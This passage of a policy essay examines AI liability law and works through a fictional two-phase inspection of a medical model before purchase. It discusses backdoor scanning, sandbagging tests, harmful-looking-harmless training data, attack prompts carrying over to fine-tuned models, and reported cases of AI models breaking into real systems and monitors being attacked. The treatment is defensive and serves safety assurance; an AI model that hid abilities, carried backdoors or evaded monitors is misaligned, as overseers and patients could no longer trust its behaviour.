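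The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over an AI company's fault, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

### The case for strict liability

In July 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had taken nearly a week to realise it was responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Porcaro (2026) uses the case to argue for strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. US courts already impose strict liability on activities such as blasting with dynamite, which can hurt people however careful the blaster is. Porcaro thinks advanced models are similar because their safeguards will always be imperfect. Under strict liability, a court would also not have to decide what careful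 AI research looks like.

Porcaro would consider making the company that hosts a model and the user who runs it jointly and severally liable. He concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers activities that risk physical harm, not stolen data or lost money. It would therefore fit the pharmacy model better than the break-in.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a more detailed proposal, a bill for state legislatures to adopt. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that "train or control" the model would be strictly, jointly and severally liable, while those that only deploy it would be exempt.

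The bill would presumably cover a software company that bought such a model and took control of it. Unlike Ashley, which promised to pay the share of the Charleston site's sellers, the company could not promise to pay its seller's share, because the bill would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer.

The proposals in Congress mostly stop short of strict liability. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that a bill on hacking by AI agents, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators liable under both civil and criminal law. Before the bill was public, Hawley described a standard of reckless design for AI firms and reckless deployment for users, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At a hearing on September 30, the law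 professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so under Hawley's standard a buyer who tested a model and ignored the result would be more exposed to liability than one who never tested it.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, another federal draft, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A separate Senate draft would give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

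### Objections, and the effect on open weights

Strict liability may discourage useful releases, especially of open weights. Suppose that after sensible testing a model still has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm, or $5 million in expected harm. A company that expects to earn $30 million from the model will release it under either strict liability or a negligence rule. Another company would give the weights away, gaining $2 million in publicity while users gain $40 million. It would release them under a negligence rule, because it tested properly and would owe nothing. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $3 million and would keep the weights private, even though the public would be better off with the release.

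The Institute for Law & AI answers that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model whose social value exceeds its social cost should still be profitable. That argument works for the first company but not for the second, which can't charge its users. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it gives more weight to benefits that go to other people. But if the expected harm were $50 million, keeping the weights private would be right, and a negligence rule would not ensure that.

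Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or modified version for five years. The developer can't recall the weights or supervise whoever modifies them. A US state would also struggle to collect damages from a developer in Beijing, so the rule might mainly deter American releases and leave companies like Airbnb more dependent on Chinese models.

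Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns of the effect on open models too. He adds that strict liability might not work, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. One reason it might not work is that a company worth $200 million would go bankrupt before paying for a $1 billion catastrophe, so it has little financial incentive to prevent the last $800 million of harm.

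Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents liability as an incentive to identify risks and test for them before release. Ramakrishnan expects the opposite for poorly understood risks, because whatever a developer finds and discloses could become evidence against it. He concludes that government bodies or neutral outside experts need the power to make sure developers investigate. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that liability is no substitute for regulation. Another option is to reward companies that investigate, as Congress did for land buyers.

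### What happened to California's safe harbour

The best-known attempt to do this for AI was California's SB 813. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a version in which a company could volunteer for certification by an independent organisation and receive some protection from liability in return. Pillsbury described the protection in the original bill as a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. A later version reduced this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators then deleted the presumption.

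Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies, opposed the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). In January 2026 TechNet, an industry group, complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives", which was fair because it had just lost its main one. On August 24 legislators also removed a planned state commission and the safety standards it would have written, as the software trade group BSA noted with approval.

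Governor Newsom signed a pared-down version of California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations, which nobody is required to hire. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

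That sentence applies to anyone who develops, modifies or uses a model, so the software company could show a court its audit of the pharmacy model. An injured patient could cite the same audit if it contained a warning. But the law defines a covered audit as a check of the controls and processes needed to comply with state law, which an auditor could complete without asking the model about a dose.

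The rules on independence are stricter than those for land. The assessed company must not control the auditor, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

Other proposals offer more protection or none.

| Proposal | What the developer does | Legal reward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, 2025 versions | Obtains certification from an approved private body | First a defence, later a presumption of reasonable care | Deleted |
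| California SB 813, final version | Volunteers for an audit | The court may consider the audit | Law from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishes safety protocols and reports, accepts EU safety rules or signs a federal agreement | No liability for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly | Last action on the legislature's page: referral to a Senate panel, February 18, 2026 |
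| Federal RISE Act | Publishes documents on the model's training, tests and limits | Immunity for some errors when professionals use the model | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Must hire an outside auditor every year | None; audits are compulsory for large developers | Enacted by August 2026 |

OpenAI supports the Illinois shield, whose terms are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) and on BillTrack50. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the shield offered "near total protection" in return for "a very weak requirement". The text of the RISE Act is on Congress.wiki.

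Several states have taken up independent verification. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists a Virginia measure on verification organisations among those enacted by August, and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would license such organisations. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a separate federal draft that would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year.

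Industry groups object that AI auditing barely exists as a profession. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), they wrote that it has no standard procedures or rules of conduct for auditors. But site assessments had no standard procedure either when Congress first offered a defence against liability to buyers who inspected, and that defence gave people a reason to write one. California is starting with the auditors and has offered companies little reason to use them.

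### Point by point against the Superfund law

| | Superfund law | US law on AI models now | Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays without fault? | Present owners and operators, and those responsible for the waste | Sellers of some defective products, if a model counts as one | Companies that train or control a frontier model, after a catastrophe |
| Does liability follow ownership? | Yes | Mostly no; it follows the company that caused the harm, with exceptions for successors | Partly; it follows control |
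| Can one party owe everything? | Yes, if nobody can separate the harm | Depends on the state | Yes, among the developers |
| Can a buyer earn a defence before the purchase? | Yes | No, but testing is evidence of care | None in the summary |

The safe harbours for AI mostly protect developers who document or certify their own models, whereas the Superfund defences protect a buyer who inspects someone else's property. The final version of SB 813 could help a buyer of an AI model, but only as one piece of evidence among others.

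A land buyer needs a special defence because strict liability applies even to buyers who were careful. The buyer of an AI model can already defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it tested the model properly, so a statutory defence would mainly add certainty. The defence would be much more useful if strict liability became law for AI models. Combining strict liability with this defence would produce something close to a negligence rule in which the legislature, not a jury, decides which tests are enough.

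### Whether a defence would reward a weak test

A buyer who receives the same protection for any inspection will choose the cheapest one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 5% chance of a defect that would cause $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $500,000. A cheap test costs $20,000 and catches 20% of such defects, while a thorough one costs $200,000 and catches 70%. A buyer who finds the defect declines the purchase at no cost.

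| Rule | Buyer's expected cost, cheap test | Buyer's expected cost, thorough test | Buyer's choice | Expected harm left to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $420,000 | $350,000 | Thorough | Nothing |
| Full defence after either test | $20,000 | $200,000 | Cheap | $400,000 |
| Half the damages after either test | $220,000 | $275,000 | Cheap | $200,000 |
| Full defence after the thorough test only | $420,000 | $200,000 | Thorough | $150,000 |

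Giving buyers a full defence whichever test they use is worse than giving them no defence. Halving the protection is not enough, because a buyer who could use either test would be better off choosing the thorough one only if they remained liable for more than 72% of the damages. Specifying the test works better. A legislature could require inspectors to use methods that have found a certain share of planted defects without wrongly flagging too many sound models, and could stop recognising a method when a better one appears.

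Even the last rule leaves victims with $150,000 of expected harm, unless they can recover it from someone else. When a land buyer's defence succeeds, the polluter may still be liable, and a federal trust fund exists for cases where nobody can pay, but AI has no such fund. A fair version of the defence would at least keep the developer liable, and might make protected buyers pay into a fund for cases where the developer has dissolved.

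### Whether a model's buyer deserves the same defence

Unlike the land buyer, who did not put the solvent in the ground, the software company sends out a new wrong answer each time a pharmacist mentions the brand. It also earns money from the service and can switch it off. This is a strong reason not to copy the Superfund defence unchanged. A more natural comparison is with a shop that sells someone else's defective product, which product liability law often holds liable along with the maker.

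But an owner of land can also cause new harm after the purchase, so the Superfund defences come with continuing obligations like the ones Ashley neglected. A model's buyer could have similar duties, such as monitoring its answers, investigating complaints, and restricting or withdrawing the model once there was good reason to suspect a defect.

The defence could then cover the October patient's illness if the company had run the required tests and had no warning. If a pharmacist reported the wrong dose that month and the company left the model running, it would have no defence against a claim by a third patient who fell ill in November. The model might also need new tests after each significant update, because the company's changes could introduce a new defect.

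## A two-phase inspection tried on an example sale

Suppose a hospital-software firm agrees to buy a developer with 14 employees for $30 million. The developer has one product, a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from an open-weight model. It drafts discharge letters and answers doctors' questions about drugs. Three clinics use it now, and the buyer plans to install it in 200 hospitals. The sale closes in ten weeks, and until then the buyer can withdraw if an inspection finds a serious defect.

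The companies and their files are fictional, but the inspection uses methods that researchers have tried on real models. Its order comes from site assessments, which start with records and then move on to tests.

The seller may worry that the buyer will learn its secrets and then withdraw. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that company takeovers already solve this problem with a "clean room", an isolated place where a few specialists examine confidential files. In this sale, the inspector works in the clean room and the buyer receives only the report.

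### Phase I: ancestry, data and past trouble

The inspector starts by asking for an AI bill of materials. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends that this document list the model's architecture, training data sources, fine-tuning history, the components it depends on and every later modification. The developer has never written one, so the inspector has to assemble it from the files.

The model's public description names a well-known open-weight model as its base, but this may be wrong. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. It also mentions Reflection-70B, which its promoters marketed as a breakthrough in 2024. Other developers then compared its weights and found that the evidence did not support the promoters' claims.

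The inspector can make the same kind of comparison here, because anyone can download the supposed base. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a score, computed only from two models' weights, for detecting whether they are related, either because one descends from the other or because they share an ancestor. It correctly sorted ten public models into three related and seven unrelated ones. It also distinguishes a fine-tuned copy from a model that learned to imitate another's answers. The inspector uses the score to confirm that the two models are related, but can't tell from it whether there was another model in between.

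In the training code, the inspector finds a configuration file that loads an altered copy of the base model. An anonymous user had changed the copy to answer more medical questions, then uploaded it to a public site. The seller's founder had forgotten about it. Code is a realistic place to find such a dependency. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced hidden dependencies by cross-checking papers, model descriptions, dataset descriptions and code, and found some that the models' own developers hadn't known about. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 27.9% of model producers and 31.4% of model users had managed to trace the ancestry of a model they wanted to reuse.

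The inspection next covers the training data and logs. The developer fine-tuned on 48,000 conversations. Doctors wrote 30,000 of them and another AI model wrote the rest, but nobody recorded which model. Two months of logs are missing. Someone downloading a free model would usually have even less information. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, and it advises users to treat a missing declaration as a risk signal in itself.

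The inspector then compares the developer's test questions with the training data and finds that a fifth of the questions in the drug-safety test were also in the data. The model's excellent score on that test is therefore weak evidence of its ability. The developer never tested the model's hacking skills. On a chemistry test, the model scores 31%, while the base model it was fine-tuned from scores 43%. Fine-tuning on medical conversations may have made the model worse at chemistry, or it may be scoring below its actual ability.

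The clinics have sent in 60 complaints, two of them about the model agreeing with a doctor who stated the wrong dose. The inspector also asks how the developer decided which usage records to search for other problems, because even a careful search can start from the wrong set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, and the company noticed the omission only while gathering files for an outside evaluator. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

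Finally, the inspector interviews five employees separately and asks each what they would test with another month and which results the company left out of its sales material. The engineer who chose the altered copy no longer works there and does not reply to messages.

The Phase I report ends with a list of suspicions and the test that each one calls for.

| Suspicion | Test in Phase II |
|---|---|
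| An anonymous user altered the base model and could have planted a backdoor | Backdoor scan, and a comparison with the official base |
| The model may defer to doctors who are wrong | Investigator agent, with scenarios about doses |
| The low chemistry score may understate the model's ability | Chemistry test after training a copy on correct answers |
| Nobody has measured its hacking ability | Hacking test, before and after the same kind of training |

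It also lists three data gaps: the unidentified model that wrote 18,000 conversations, the missing logs, and the engineer who did not reply. The first matters most because those conversations could have passed on the unidentified model's faults. *Model Maps* (2026) encourages research on inferring such undisclosed dependencies, but the methods give only probabilities, so the inspector reports the gap as unresolved.

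### Phase II: three tests and a fixed set

The inspector first runs the investigator agent 16 times with each of the two tools that did best in AuditBench, the batch tools for text completion and user sampling. If every run produces ten guesses, someone has to sort 320 guesses, which takes about 27 hours at five minutes each.

Two guesses seem worth following up. One is that the model defers to senior doctors. The inspector writes 200 questions that contain a wrong dose and asks each one twice, once as a senior consultant and once as a junior doctor. The model accepts the wrong dose 31% of the time from the consultant and 6% from the junior doctor. This deference is a dangerous defect in a model used in a hospital.

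For the backdoor scan, the inspector uses Microsoft's scanner and the comparison with a trusted model. The scanner needs the model's output probabilities and attention patterns, but it only has to run the model, not retrain it, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. The two methods can work together. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied their comparison score to 512 outputs their Voldemort model had written freely, the only relevant one ranked second. The outputs ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a person still had to recognise the clue. In the example, neither method finds anything. The inspector records this as only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because the methods' creators tested them on models of at most 14 billion weights, a fifth of this model's size.

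The capability tests require training a copy of the model on correct answers. In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues allowed the blue team up to sixteen demonstrations per test, few enough for a specialist to write in a few days. After training, the chemistry score rises from 31% to 45%, which is about the base model's score, and the hacking score rises from 8% to 19%. The inspector reports the higher figures and draws no conclusion about whether the model was sandbagging.

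The inspector also runs a fixed set of safety tests that no record called for, in case the records were misleading.

The developer fine-tunes the model again so that it stops deferring to consultants. This changes the weights, so the inspector repeats Phase II and this time finds nothing.

### The access and hours each step needs

These hours are rough estimates for one model and one round of tests.

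| Step | What the inspector needs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Weights of the model and its base, training code | 25 |
| Training data and logs | The datasets themselves, not a summary | 40 |
| Earlier tests and incidents | Full results, complaints, usage records | 25 |
| Interviews | Five employees, separately | 15 |
| Phase I report | | 15 |
| Investigator agent | Control over the format of the input, beyond a chat window | 50 |
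| Backdoor scan | Weights and internal activity, a trusted base model | 30 |
| Capability tests after training | Permission to train a copy, correct answers | 50 |
| Fixed safety tests | Ordinary use of the model | 10 |
| Phase II report | | 20 |

Phase I takes 120 hours and Phase II takes 160. At $250 an hour, the inspection costs $70,000, or $110,000 with the second round of tests. Computing costs are extra.

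The sandbagging game suggests that 160 hours is not excessive. The blue team had up to 48 person-hours per model and had prepared many of its methods beforehand, but it still misclassified most of the models. An inspector who had to build the tools from scratch would need far more time than the table allows.

### What a clean report is worth

After the second round, the firm has a clean report. How much it should reassure the firm depends on three numbers: the chance *p* that a model like this has a serious defect, the share *c* of defects that the inspection catches, and the share *f* of sound models that it wrongly flags. The chance that a model with a clean report has a defect anyway is

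*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose *p* is 5% and *f* is 10%. Of 1,000 such models, 50 have a defect and 950 are sound. An inspection that catches half the defects clears 25 defective models and 855 sound ones, so 25 of the 880 clean reports, or 2.8%, are wrong.

| Share of defects caught | Chance of a defect after a clean report | Chance of a defect after a warning |
|---|---|---|
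| 22% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 88% | 0.7% | 32% |

The catch rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rate for a whole inspection of a model on the market. The lowest is about what AuditBench's investigator averaged on the hardest models, and the highest is what Microsoft's scanner achieved on backdoors its own researchers planted. At a 22% catch rate, the firm has paid $110,000 to lower its estimate from 5% to 4.4%.

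Even with the best test, about two-thirds of warnings are false, so how the firm responds to a warning also matters. Suppose a defect would cost the firm $100,000 at each of its 200 hospitals, or $20 million in total, and a sound model is worth $4 million more to the firm than the price. After a warning, the firm could abandon the deal, or it could spend another $100,000 on a second check that always shows whether the model has the defect, which is a generous assumption. The firm's average gain from the inspection, before subtracting the inspection's own cost, is shown below.

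| Share of defects caught | Abandons the deal after any warning | Pays for a second check |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | −$204,000 | $165,000 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $388,000 |
| 88% | $324,000 | $690,000 |

A buyer who abandons the deal after every warning can be worse off than one who never inspects, because they reject too many good models. The second check makes the inspection worth buying at all three catch rates, even at $110,000. The second check works here because the consultant problem was easy to reproduce. A warning based only on an odd score from the model's internal activity would be much harder to confirm or rule out.

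The 10% rate applies to the whole inspection. If each of three independent tests wrongly flagged 10% of sound models, the inspection would flag 27% of them.

### Clean records can hide harmful training data

In a land assessment, the records usually show where to dig, but an AI developer's records could mislead the inspector because harmful training data can look harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

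This can happen without anyone trying to get past a screen. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models on false facts and found that the same falsehood did less damage when the training text described a world in which it was true. The datasets did not visibly differ in harmful content. One method that measures a model's internal response to the data could detect that the facts were false, but could not predict how badly the data would misalign the model. A medical dataset with outdated advice might pose a similar problem.

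The damage was broad, however, so ordinary tests could still detect it after training. Phase II includes a fixed set of tests for this reason. An inspector who tested only for problems the records suggested would have no reason to look for misalignment caused by data that seemed fine.

The inspector should also report each kind of misbehaviour separately, rather than giving only an overall score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in different ways. The difference would matter greatly to a hospital if one model were sometimes rude and another sometimes recommended a dangerous drug.

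### When the report expires

After the sale, the firm will probably fine-tune the model on its own hospital notes, which can make the report worthless. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies how training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice, can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Training on one selected 5% of the bad examples produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for a different 5%.

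The report should therefore identify exactly which model it covers. The inspector can calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single number in the file. At closing, the firm calculates the hash again and checks that it matches. The inspector should also record the standing instructions and settings used in the tests, since changing those can alter the model's behaviour without changing the hash.

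A model's hash can change even if its behaviour doesn't. To run a model on cheaper hardware, engineers often store its weights with fewer digits, which changes every part of the file. With Thakur and Khoury's score, the inspector can still identify such a copy as a descendant, but would have to rerun some tests to know whether it behaves the same.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly advises customers to update their file on an AI supplier whenever the model's version changes. As with a site assessment, some parts of the inspection can stay valid longer than others. The original model's ancestry will not change, so the firm can keep that part of Phase I and add details of the new training data. Phase II results apply only to the weights the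 inspector tested.

Repeating all of Phase II after every monthly update would cost about $480,000 a year. The firm could instead spend about $105,000 a year by running the ten-hour fixed set after most updates and all of Phase II twice a year. But a backdoor or dangerous ability introduced in March might then go unnoticed until June.

The report also needs an expiry date, even if nobody changes the weights, because an attacker may publish a new way to bypass the model's safeguards, or researchers may find a better way to bring out hidden abilities.

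### A defect that travels with the weights

Unlike a contaminated site, the model will be copied after the sale. The firm plans to make 200 copies, and any defect will be in all of them. If the firm bought 200 separate plots of land, each with a 2.8% chance of contamination, it could expect to clean up five or six. With 200 copies of one model, there is a 2.8% chance that all 200 hospitals will have the defect. The average loss is the same, but the firm can't spread the risk. It can limit the loss by installing the model in ten hospitals first. If the defect shows up there, it costs $1 million instead of $20 million.

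Defects also pass from a base model to the models built on it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites research by Tan and colleagues, who found that attack prompts developed on a base model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models. The inspector should therefore test the developer's version against every published attack on the base model. A thorough inspection of a popular base model could save many buyers some of this work, but anything it missed would affect all of them.

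Old copies are another problem. The three clinics run the version that defers to consultants, and a former contractor may still have it on a laptop. The purchase contract can require everyone to delete it, but the inspector can't prove they did. In Phase I, the inspector should ask for a list of everyone who has received the weights, so the firm at least knows whom to warn.

### Who would inspect

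Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They estimated the costs themselves, and the estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Cost | What a buyer could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks; queries to several versions of the model, a few internal documents | $300,000-$600,000 | Whether standard tests bring out dangerous abilities |
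| 2 | Months; some access to the model's internals, samples of logs and data, interviews | $1 million or more | Whether the company picked its favourable results, and some evidence on sandbagging |
| 3 | Years; all weights, data and decisions | Perhaps several million dollars a year | Most attempts at concealment |
| 4 | Continuous, including checks on the hardware | Perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even by a determined company |

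In January 2026 they judged the first level achievable immediately and the fourth infeasible. The inspection in the example falls between the first two. It examines the model more deeply than level 1, because the inspector has the weights and may train a copy, but it covers much less of the company. Like both levels, it could miss a fraud. For example, the seller could have given an edited copy of the training data to the inspector, who might never have known.

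The inspection's price in the example may also be too low. At $250 an hour, $300,000 would pay for 1,200 hours, more than four times the number the example allows for one round. Auditing a large company accounts for some of the difference, but probably not all. An inspection that caught only 22% of defects would no longer be worth buying in the example at $300,000, even with the second check.

Some large developers have begun to let outsiders work inside the company, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls an embedded assessment. In March 2026 an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The example's Phase I would take one person about as long. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group,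 later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved.

The heads of both companies have since committed to more of this. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, which would help customers who rent a model from one of these companies. A small developer is unlikely to host a permanent team, but the firm could require three weeks of similar access as a condition of the purchase.

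Access makes a large difference to what an outsider's opinion is worth. In October 2026 METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's own internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Such a review can tell a buyer whether a developer's argument is sound, but it can't check the facts in the argument. (METR expects different terms in future.)

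Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, and the annual audits start on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which may differ in detail from the signed law, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of that threshold, so the law would not cover the developer in the example.

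Where the law does apply, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including its own published safety framework, and the developer must publish the report with redactions. A buyer would learn whether the company keeps its promises about catastrophic risks. A fault like deferring to consultants would probably fall outside the audit, since the act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

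The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 asks for an external auditor to assess whether a company's controls on its models are working, including those for alignment and for hacking, biological and chemical risks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six signatories are to hire their auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Until the auditors publish something, a buyer learns little from the accord beyond the fact that the auditors exist.

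None of these arrangements would lead to an inspection of the small developer, so the hospital-software firm has to hire an inspector itself. Licensed verification organisations may eventually make that easier, but Virginia's law on them only directs officials to study the idea, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Meanwhile, the firm could choose an inspector who does no other work for the seller, pay the same fee whatever the result, and ask for evidence that the inspector's methods work.

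The best evidence would be a blind trial in which the inspector examines a mix of sound models and models with planted defects. The results would replace the invented numbers in the formula, but a small trial would leave a lot of uncertainty. An inspector who found 10 of 20 planted defects could have a true catch rate from about 27% to 73%. With the same 5% prior and 10% false alarms, a clean report would leave a 4.1% chance of a defect if the catch rate were 27%, and a 1.6% chance if it were 73%.
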